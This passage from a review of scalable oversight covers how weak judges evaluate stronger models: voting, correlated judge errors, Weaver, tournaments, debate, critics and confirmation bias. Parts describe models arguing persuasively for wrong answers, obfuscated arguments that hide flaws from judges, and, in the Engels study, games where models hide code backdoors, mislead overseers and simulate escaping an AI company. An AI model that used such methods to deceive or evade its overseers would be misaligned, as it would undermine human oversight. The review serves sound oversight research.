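The best search settings depended on the task. Keeping one text and trying 16 continuations worked best for writing positive film reviews. For summaries, keeping eight texts and trying two continuations of each worked better, probably because a search that keeps more texts is less likely to get stuck with a poor early choice.

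These tasks suit step-by-step judging because tone and style are visible in almost any passage. A small model can detect that a review has turned negative before the review is finished. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method also works on tasks with right and wrong answers.

### A proof that step judging can make a generator reliable

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verify to Amplify* that a learned step judge can turn a weak generator into a reliable one on tasks with correct and incorrect steps. The generator redraws each step until the judge accepts it, and the system answers "I don't know" after too many draws. For example, a generator with a 10 percent chance of getting each of 20 steps right would produce a correct solution about once in 10^20 attempts without a judge. With a perfect step judge, it would need about 200 single-step draws.

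The theorem limits how often the final system gives a wrong solution and how often it gives up. The limit on wrong solutions depends on how many wrong steps the judge accepts while learning, and wrong rejections mainly make the system give up more often. The result needs several conditions:

- From any correct partial solution, the generator has at least some known minimum chance of producing a correct next step. Several generators can share this job, and problems where none of them can do it may end in "I don't know".
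- Each step can be checked using only the problem and the steps before it, and a correct step never leads to a dead end.
- The type of judge in training includes one that is right about every step.
- An expert correctly labels the steps that come up during training.
- The generator stays the same, and new problems come from the same source as the training problems.

A judge weaker than the generator can sometimes meet these conditions. Balcan and colleagues give the example of river-crossing puzzles, in which a farmer must ferry items across without leaving the wrong ones together. A judge can learn to recognize legal moves without ever accepting an illegal one, even if it can't solve any of the puzzles. But a legal move can be pointless, such as rowing back and forth, so the labels also have to reflect progress.

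The need for an expert is the harder condition to meet in oversight. The judge can be weak at producing solutions, but the expert must reliably recognise wrong steps from a generator that may be more capable than they are. If the expert misses a subtle error, the judge learns to miss it too. Known solutions can replace the expert if each training problem has only a few correct solutions and the developer has them all. But the guarantee does not extend from solved problems to harder ones, because they come from a different source. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that automatic methods for labelling steps are still limited to narrow fields such as mathematics.

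The developer also can't collect all the labels in advance by recording an expert judge's decisions. Balcan and colleagues prove that training on those labels can produce many more wrong acceptances than training on labelled steps that arise from the learner's own decisions. When the learner wrongly rejects a step, the generator may respond with unusual proposals that the expert would never see, because the expert never makes that mistake. Replacing the generator creates a similar problem, since the guarantee covers only the generator used in training.

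### Checking a step and predicting where it leads

A judge of partial work may have to decide whether a step follows from the ones before it or whether the path will eventually succeed. Checking that a step follows is usually easier than checking a whole solution, because the judge can examine one inference at a time. If the generator can resample rejected steps, step-by-step judging helps a weak judge most with this kind of check. The check still misses faults that no single step contains, such as a valid proof of the wrong statement.

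Predicting whether partial work will succeed is often harder than judging a finished solution, because the evidence does not exist yet. Yu and colleagues found that the value judge kept viable paths more often when the generator finished each path before the judge scored it. Each early prediction also adds a risk that the search will discard every correct path.

A weak judge is therefore safer rejecting steps it can show to be wrong than ranking approaches by how promising they look. In the counting problem, it can list the multiples of 5 and reject the claim that there are 25. If it ranked approaches by promise, it might drop the less familiar one of subtracting the 40 numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 from 100, which also gives 60.

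## Spending the extra computation on the judge

So far, the extra computation has gone to generating more candidates or searching more widely. A developer can instead use it for judging, by asking one judge many times, asking several judges, or giving a judge longer to reason. If many weak judgements combine into a strong one, this would raise the ratio T/F, which extra candidates can't do.

### Repeating a judgement

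The hopeful case rests on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each vote is right more often than not and the votes are independent, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of votes and approaches 100 percent.

The judge in the theorem example accepts 80 percent of correct proofs and 20 percent of wrong ones, and one proof in ten is correct. If the judge instead evaluates each proof nine times, with independent errors, and accepts it by majority vote, the acceptance rate rises to 98 percent for correct proofs (T) and falls to 2 percent for wrong ones (F).

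Independence here means that the judge has the same 20 percent chance of accepting any wrong proof on every call. In practice, some wrong proofs are more convincing than others. Suppose the judge always accepts one in ten wrong proofs, because it can't see the flaw, and accepts each of the others on one call in nine. It still accepts 20 percent of wrong proofs on a single call, so a test with one call per proof could not distinguish the two cases. The table shows the share of accepted proofs that are correct.

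| Calls per proof | Independent errors | Some flaws always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 49% | 43% |
| 5 | 64% | 49% |
| 9 | 85% | 52% |
| 15 | 96% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 53% |

With enough calls, F becomes the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts more than half the time, and T becomes the share of correct candidates that it accepts more than half the time. A developer can estimate both shares by calling the judge several times on each candidate in a labelled sample.

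### When voting lowers precision

Voting still helped in that example, but it can also do harm. Iyengar proves when this happens. Let T_1 and F_1 be the acceptance rates for one call, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k calls, with k odd. With unlimited candidates, the majority gives lower precision than one call exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

Voting lowers precision if it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones, because the judge affects precision only through T/F in the odds formula.

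In Iyengar's example, 40 percent of candidates are correct. The judge always accepts 90 percent of these and always rejects the rest, so T is 90 percent for any number of calls. Of the wrong candidates, 60 percent are convincing, and the judge accepts each of these on three calls in four. It accepts each of the others on one call in 20. A single call therefore accepts 47 percent of wrong candidates on average, while a majority vote over many calls accepts 60 percent, because it nearly always accepts the convincing ones and rejects the others. Precision falls from 56 to 50 percent.

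Voting can improve precision even when it raises F. If the judge instead accepts each correct candidate on 60 percent of calls, voting raises T from 60 to 100 percent. F rises from 47 to 60 percent as before, but precision improves from 46 to 53 percent.

Iyengar tested the condition with the judge described earlier, which sends each call to one of eight language models at random. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, moving from one call to nine raised F by a factor of 1.05, to 53.4 percent, and T by a factor of 1.03, to 95.5 percent. Because F grew by the larger factor, the judge met the condition for harm. A third of all the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Nine calls lowered the precision limit on 61 percent of problems, but the average limit hardly moved, and the success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

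On the science questions of GPQA, the same judges did not meet the condition. Nine calls cut F by a quarter and raised T by 7 percent, which added 1.2 points of success with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. Even there, nine calls per candidate was not the best use of a fixed compute budget, because each call took as much computation as another candidate. A developer has to measure both effects on the task at hand.

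### Panels of different judges

Asking different models should help more than asking one model repeatedly, if they make different mistakes. In a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the votes carry about as much independent evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli estimates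 that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Had their errors been independent, that figure would have been 99.99 percent. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. But the effective number of independent judges was also about two on RewardBench, a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two answers.

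In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared weak and strong judges on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three frontier judges in the table are GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the mixed panel also includes three Gemini models.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
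| Three frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Judging together, the five small models scored 4.5 points above their individual average, but still far below a single frontier model. If their errors had been independent, the gain would have been about 12 points. The frontier models made few errors but shared many of them, even though they came from different companies.

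The errors of small and frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07, so the mixed panel had the most independent evidence. It was still slightly less accurate than the three frontier models because its weaker members' votes counted equally. Adding weaker models to an equal vote can therefore increase independence while reducing accuracy.

When judges share errors, counting their votes as independent observations also overstates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs from one RewardBench category and tested whether ten judges' votes favoured the better answers. In 28 percent of the sets, the result was statistically significant only if the test treated the votes as independent.

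### Weaver: weighting judges by their patterns of agreement

If equal votes waste the better judges, a natural remedy is to give them more weight. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, do this with a method called Weaver, which needs very few labelled answers. It combines language models that give verdicts with models trained to give scores, in five steps:

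1. Rescale every judge's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Turn the scores into accept-or-reject votes. Correct answers for about 1 percent of the problems, often only five to ten, help set the threshold and supply an estimate of base accuracy.
3. Drop judges that accept or reject almost everything, unless that fits the share of answers that are correct.
4. Estimate T and F for each remaining judge from how often the judges agree with each other.
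5. Combine the votes and choose the candidate most likely to be correct. An acceptance multiplies the odds by that judge's T/F, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − T)/(1 − F).

Step 4 works because accurate judges agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose that each judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong candidates and that errors are independent. If two judges have accuracies a and b, then

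2 × (share of candidates on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Say judges A and B agree on 74 percent of candidates, A and C on 58 percent, and B and C on 56 percent. The three equations give accuracies of 90, 80 and 60 percent, without anyone having labelled a single candidate. (They also fit accuracies of 10, 20 and 40 percent, so the method has to assume that most judges beat chance.)

Now suppose B and C have the same accuracies as before but share some mistakes, so they agree on 64 percent of candidates. The same equations would estimate A's accuracy at 76 percent and B's at 96 percent. A, the best judge, would lose weight to B because B and C appear to confirm each other. Weaver relies on the same assumption of independence, and dropping poor judges reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

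Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

These gains look inconsistent with Kohli's finding that weighted voting and similar methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between a real panel and an independent one. One likely reason for the difference is that Kohli's nine judges were about equally accurate, while the success rates of Weaver's judges differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting helps most when some judges are much better than others, because it limits the influence of the poor ones.

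The results provide little evidence about oversight by weaker judges, because "weak" here means imperfect. The conference abstract of *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* calls the judges "smaller" and gives an average of 86.2 percent. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues' list of judges includes the generator itself, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, and reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. Their main comparison also omits the answers those judges would have written alone, so it can't show whether Weaver passes the own-attempt test. In a version where the generator and all the judges had 8 billion parameters or fewer, Weaver averaged 70.0 percent, against 57.2 percent for the most common answer and coverage of 97.4 percent. Judges no larger than the generator therefore improved on the most common answer, but they still failed to find many of the correct answers.

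In Iyengar's later test, choosing the candidate with the highest published Weaver score gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on MATH-500, but only about 43 percent on GPQA. The GPQA result is no better than one attempt by the generator, and worse than a single call to a random judge. Iyengar used candidates from Llama 3.1 and fewer of them per question, but neither difference clearly explains such a large gap. Anyone relying on a weighted panel should first test it on labelled questions from the field where they will use it.

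### Longer reasoning and direct comparison

A judge can also use extra computation to do something different on each call. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares judging a whole mathematics solution eight times and taking the majority verdict with judging each step in a separate call. The two methods use about the same amount of computation, since each solution has about eight steps. The task was to find the first faulty paragraph, if there was one. The table gives F1 scores, which reward both finding errors and avoiding false alarms.

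| Judge | One pass | Eight votes | Step by step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

For both judges, examining each step worked better than repeating the evaluation, probably because it makes the judge attend to passages it would skim in a single reading. Combining the two methods worked best, which suggests that some errors were random and others came from superficial checking.

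The same study then used reasoning judges to select answers. With similar total computation, choosing among 8 candidates with a judge that reasons at length scored 4.3 to 6.6 points higher than choosing among 64 with a judge that outputs a score directly. The judges that worked step by step rejected more correct answers, but the answers they accepted were right more often, which suits a developer who can generate more candidates. However, the tasks covered only mathematics, programming and science questions, and many of the judges were larger than the generators.

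Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, combined repetition with comparison. They drew 200 candidates per problem and had a model check promising ones 50 times each. Each time, it rewrote the solution as a formal proof and then looked for errors. If the top three candidates had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, finding where each pair diverged and deciding which solution was right at that point.

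When the judge compares two candidate solutions, the points where they diverge show where a mistake may be, a clue it doesn't get from a single candidate. On 500 competition problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose 457 correct answers from its own candidates without this final comparison stage and 467 with it. Comparison doesn't provide this clue if every candidate makes the same mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also used the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge Pro's answers, which is closer to weak oversight. Each figure is the number of problems solved in a single run.

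| Problems | Flash, one attempt | Pro, one attempt | Pro's most common answer | Pro judged by Flash | Pro judged by Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 407 | 426 | 460 | 456 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 96 | 104 | 118 | 119 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 65 | 63 | 75 | 84 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (15) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Selection by Flash passed both the single-draw test and the own-attempt test on every set. But on the two larger mathematics sets, it did no better than taking Pro's most common answer, which requires no judge. It gained more on the other two sets, where Flash was about as good as Pro at single attempts.

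A judge is most valuable when the correct answer is rare. On one AIME problem, 124 of Pro's 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. A vote among the solutions would have failed however many Pro produced. But when Pro judged the solutions, it scored the correct one 0.98 and the highest-scoring wrong one 0.76.

In these experiments, on problems with at least one correct candidate, Pro chose correctly more often as the number of candidates grew. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution written clearly enough to verify. Goodhart's law predicts the opposite effect, but rare flaws in the judge had little chance to appear with at most 200 candidates.

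### Knockout tournaments

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, build the whole selection from comparisons. They pair N candidates at random, have a model compare each pair K times, and send the majority winner to the next round until one candidate remains. Let q be the lowest chance, over all pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate, that a single comparison picks the correct one. If q is above one half, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most

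(1 − p)^N + log₂N × e^(−2K(q − ½)²)

when N is a power of two. The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct, and the second limits the chance that a correct candidate loses along the way.

If p is 10 percent and q is 60 percent, the formula guarantees a correct answer at least 90 percent of the time with 32 candidates and 217 comparisons per pair, which takes about 6,700 comparisons in total. Adding candidates while making only one comparison per pair also works in theory, but far more slowly. If each comparison is right 60 percent of the time, reaching a 90 percent chance of a correct answer takes 22 rounds, or about four million candidates.

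Repeated comparisons are therefore guaranteed to turn a slight advantage into near certainty, but only if the judge has that advantage for every pair of correct and wrong answers to the problem. Average accuracy above one half across many problems is not enough. If the judge prefers one wrong answer to the correct ones even 51 percent of the time, more comparisons make that answer more likely to win.

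Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting lowered one model's accuracy and raised another's on a small set of pairs that had been difficult for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o picked the right answer 43 percent of the time with one call and 35 percent with a majority vote of five. o1-preview's accuracy rose from 85 percent with one call to 92 percent with the majority vote.

On the GPQA questions, Chen and colleagues used a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to write and compare answers. Accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent as N grew to 64. On problems that had both right and wrong candidates, and where comparisons had earlier favoured correct answers, it rose from 55 to 80 percent. They also describe a league version, which picks the candidate with the best average record against several opponents. It can tolerate some mistaken comparisons, but a wrong answer that is unusually persuasive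 against most opponents still wins.

### What repetition cannot supply

Repeating the judgment removes errors that vary from call to call but not those that recur. Some recurring errors can be exposed by having the judge look at the work differently, either by reading it step by step or by comparing candidates. Neither method helps when the judge lacks the necessary knowledge. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect comparisons to help less on knowledge-heavy questions, such as those in philosophy, than in engineering, where the judge can weigh two lines of reasoning side by side.

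Such a judge needs information from outside its own reasoning. It can look up a disputed fact in a source, recalculate a figure with a program, or run code to see what it does. These checks can expose a wrong answer that the judge finds convincing. The faulty list program described earlier would pass the original HumanEval tests on each of nine runs, but it would fail a new test with a decimal in it.

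New sources of evidence can also miss errors. A test written by the same model that judged the code may omit the case the judge missed, and a reference work may repeat a common mistake. To find out whether a new source is worth the extra computation, a developer can collect wrong candidates that the judge accepts on most calls and count how many the source shows to be wrong.

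## Debate and critique as help for the judge

A strong model can also supply new evidence. If the judge cannot find the flaw in a proof, a second copy of the generator may be able to point it out. Confirming a flaw usually takes less skill than finding it.

The best-known version of this idea is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two strong models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one strong model argues unopposed for one answer. In the standard form, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right half the time.

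### What selection does to each side

In consultancy, choosing the most persuasive of N arguments for a wrong answer tends to select the one that best hides the error. In debate, the opponent's arguments are selected the same way, which also strengthens the case against the error. Whether the judge benefits depends on which side gains more.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, express this as a formula. A gap in ratings between two players gives the expected chance that the stronger one wins. If a model has a rating of C when it argues for correct answers and W when it argues for wrong ones, a debate between two copies of it should give:

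judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400))

Accuracy does not change if selection adds 100 points to both ratings, but it rises from 64 to 76 percent if selection widens the correct side's lead from 100 points to 200.

A consultant has no opponent, so accuracy depends on how often the judge agrees with correct consultants (T) and with wrong ones (F):

judge's accuracy = ½ × (1 + T − F)

More persuasive consultants raise both T and F, and accuracy falls if F rises faster.

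### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct early test of selection against a weak judge. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. Debates lasted three rounds, and a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text.

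In each round, a debater wrote up to 32 arguments. GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, rated how strongly each one inclined it towards the debater's answer when the opponent offered only a stock sentence. The top-rated argument went into the debate. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, so the procedure selected for arguments that the judge found convincing, without using an answer key.

The table gives the judges' accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo argued and chose the best of 16 arguments.

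| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

By the consultancy formula, the model judge agreed with correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 56 points for human judges.

The judge's accuracy rose as selection made debaters more persuasive, but fell as it made consultants more persuasive, because selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones. They also saw the gain from debate with two other model judges, although it was weaker when a different model chose the arguments. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gain levelled off beyond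 16 arguments, perhaps partly because the debaters with 32 used a more random sampling setting.

The evidence on human judges is more limited. They were less accurate when weaker models debated, but both the models and N differed in that comparison.

These results are encouraging because stronger selection made the judge more accurate, the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest. But three features of the experiment helped produce them.

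The judge lacked information rather than ability, and when Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate before the weaker Claude 2 on questions that needed no hidden text, Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. The quotation checker helped too, since judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote. The debaters had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and they often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Careful prompts reduced this, but some of the advantage of arguing for the truth may still have come from that training.

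### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, judged them.

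Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time. The own-attempt test is more demanding because it compares debate with the judge answering alone. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than alone. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves.

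On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters as capable as itself. They conclude that debate has a small benefit or none for judges of intermediate strength.

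Selection also mattered less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Debaters normally chose the best of four arguments, and reducing the four to one did not substantially lower the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training models through debate, because best-of-N approximates training with less compute.

The two studies selected arguments differently, though. Khan and colleagues had a model in the judge's position score each argument separately against the stock reply. Kenton and colleagues had the debater's own model compare four arguments and name the most persuasive. This selected less strongly for the judge's particular preferences, and from fewer candidates (four rather than 16 or 32). Their result shows that light selection by the debater did little, but not what heavy selection against the judge would do on these tasks.

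Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the strong model argued for the answer it preferred, as it would in real use. With a lone consultant, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. T and F are then nearly equal, so the judge's agreement is almost no evidence that the answer is correct. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected wrong answers much more often and correct ones somewhat more often. A developer who can draw more samples can accept the lower T, since extra draws make up for it.

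### A critic that is free to agree

Debate between two assigned answers assumes that one of them is right. If a generator is right one time in ten, two of its candidates are both wrong 81 percent of the time, and the judge still has to declare a winner. For selection, a critic that helps the judge accept or reject each candidate is more useful.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a problem and defend its solution. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree and explained why. A weaker judge, who saw the whole problem, then marked the solution right or wrong. The consultancy condition had no critic, but the strong model still defended its own solution, so neither condition forced a model to argue for an answer it had assessed as wrong.

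The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores on correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly. The last column covers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and gives the share in which it checked the solution for itself.

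| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

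The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The result is still better evidence about weak oversight than the earlier studies provide, because the judges lacked skill rather than information. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5 percent of the logic puzzles by itself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent.

In the three pairings where debate helped, F fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and T barely changed. Suppose T is 90 percent and the critic lowers F from 30 to 20 percent. T/F then rises from 3 to 4.5, and on a task where the generator is right one time in ten, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 25 to 33 percent. The gain is useful, but the result still fails the reliance test by a wide margin.

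Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

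An easier criterion, whether the strong model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict whether debate would help. The strong model met it in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed. So even if judging is easier than doing, a critic may not help a particular judge. To find out, a developer has to measure the critic and the judge on the same labelled solutions.

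Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Where debate helped, removing the later rounds left 94 to 99 percent of the judge's verdicts unchanged, so adding a critique to every candidate takes less computation. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not give the same benefit, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

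In most of its mistakes, the critic approved incorrect solutions, as one might expect when a model checks the work of a copy of itself. The judge also saw only one solution per problem, so the experiment did not test selection among several solutions.

### Widening the gap between judge and debater

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseen model and its overseer grows. They had models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to escape or mislead its overseer and the other tries to prevent it. The games were debate, the party game Mafia, hiding backdoors in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. For each game, they fitted lines relating a model's skill in each role to its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote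 on models' answers.

They then used these lines to estimate how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model approves a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and every step has to succeed. The estimates below are for a final model 400 points ahead of the first overseer, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven.

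| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden backdoors | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew. In debate, the judge contributes almost nothing at this gap, because the estimated success rate is 51.7 percent and picking a side at random would succeed half the time. The other three games have much lower success rates, but random play almost never wins them.

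The fitted lines for debate are more encouraging. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. This suggests that a developer gains more from improving the judge than from guarding against slightly more persuasive debaters. However, Engels and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier that were following instructions to deceive, and their estimates extrapolate linear trends that may not hold for stronger models.

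### Weak critics who only suggest a revision

In debate, a strong critic helps a weak judge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles by having a weak model comment on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises. The critic can suggest that the reasoning skips a case or that a condition is missing without having to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right.

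With 16 revised answers per question instead of 16 ordinary ones, coverage rose from 83.8 to 90.4 percent on the GPQA Diamond science questions and from 77.8 to 90.8 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. With a single answer, accuracy rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on the science questions, and from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on IFEval. Most of the gain on the science questions was therefore in coverage.

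Some of the gain may also come from having a second try. The strong model wrote twice to produce each revised answer, and Jin, Li and colleagues did not test revision without a critique. They did test deliberately bad critiques, choosing where possible ones that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one. Coverage on IFEval was still 88.0 percent with these critiques, so most of the improvement there did not depend on good advice. On the science questions, bad critiques removed the whole gain, so the content of the critiques did matter.

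Jin, Li and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as they would after a good critique, without seeing one. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6 percent to a peak of 68.7. On a set of 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7, but fell back to 39.3 by the last round of training. They kept only the training critiques that led to a correct revision. This requires an answer key, which an overseer would not have for work that can't be checked.

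### Arguments too tangled to check

The most serious theoretical objection to debate is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a strong model offers a proof with 200 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check ten. If the judge picks steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 5 percent. If a critic can name the false step, the judge only has to check that one. But a critic may know that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from a separate calculation, and still be unable to say which step fails. The judge's chance of finding the flaw is then still 5 percent. The judge also cannot side with every critic who objects without naming a step, because a dishonest critic could make the same objection to a correct proof.

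One reply to arguments whose flaws nobody can locate is to change the rules of debate. Elasky and colleagues cite prover-estimator debate, a 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras that aims to make such arguments less effective. They add that the formal analysis of the problem assumes a different structure from their own protocol. They are right about the theorem, but their tasks also made flaws unusually easy to show. A critic could give an input on which a program failed, or point to a square in a puzzle that broke the proposed rule. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about arguments whose flaws can't be located.

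Short arguments are another possible defence. Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words, and only 9 percent of the debates that human judges got wrong were hard to follow. The most common cause of error, in 67 percent of the debates they got wrong, was that the correct debater had chosen poor quotations. The limit kept arguments from becoming tangled, but some subjects cannot be argued in 900 words. Without a limit, model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Extra rounds also made weak judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate.

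Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use several weak models to handle long arguments. They trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to label answers, each with the help of a different debate between copies of a 14-billion-parameter model. They then trained the larger model on the averaged labels. Using different debates worked better than training all four copies on the same one. On science questions, the larger model reached 92.6 percent accuracy, compared with 91.5 percent after training on ordinary weak labels and 93.4 percent after training on correct labels. Gains on three other datasets were 0.6 or 0.7 points. Averaging can reduce the effect of a confusing passage that appears in one debate, but, as with pooled judges generally, it does not help when a false argument misleads every copy.

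### Judges who favour what they already believe

Debate also assumes that the judge weighs both sides fairly. A judge who knows that the generator is usually right may start out believing its answer and then favour information that supports it, which is known as confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in this position by telling them that a model was usually but not always right.

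In one study, 192 people answered difficult questions on which GPT-4 was known to be right 75 percent of the time. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely, and the others only talked to it. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a loss of accuracy on its correct answers would cancel a gain three times as large on its wrong ones.

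In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. With or without this guidance, they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, so time and access to outside evidence were not enough to correct the bias.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. People may have benefited largely by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy would pass the own-attempt test today, but it would lose its value as models came to know everything their overseers know.

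The most direct remedy is to hide which answer the generator prefers. Khan and colleagues did this by assigning answers to debaters at random, and their human judges tended to be underconfident. Keeping only the verdicts in which the judge was at least 75 percent confident left 65 percent of the questions and raised accuracy to 94 percent. Hiding the preference is harder when the judge reviews a single candidate, as in Elasky and colleagues' design, because the judge knows that the generator chose it. A developer could mix in wrong answers of similar quality without saying how many, so that the judge would have less reason to assume that any given answer was right.

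## Outputs shaped to please the judge, and the case of AI-run research

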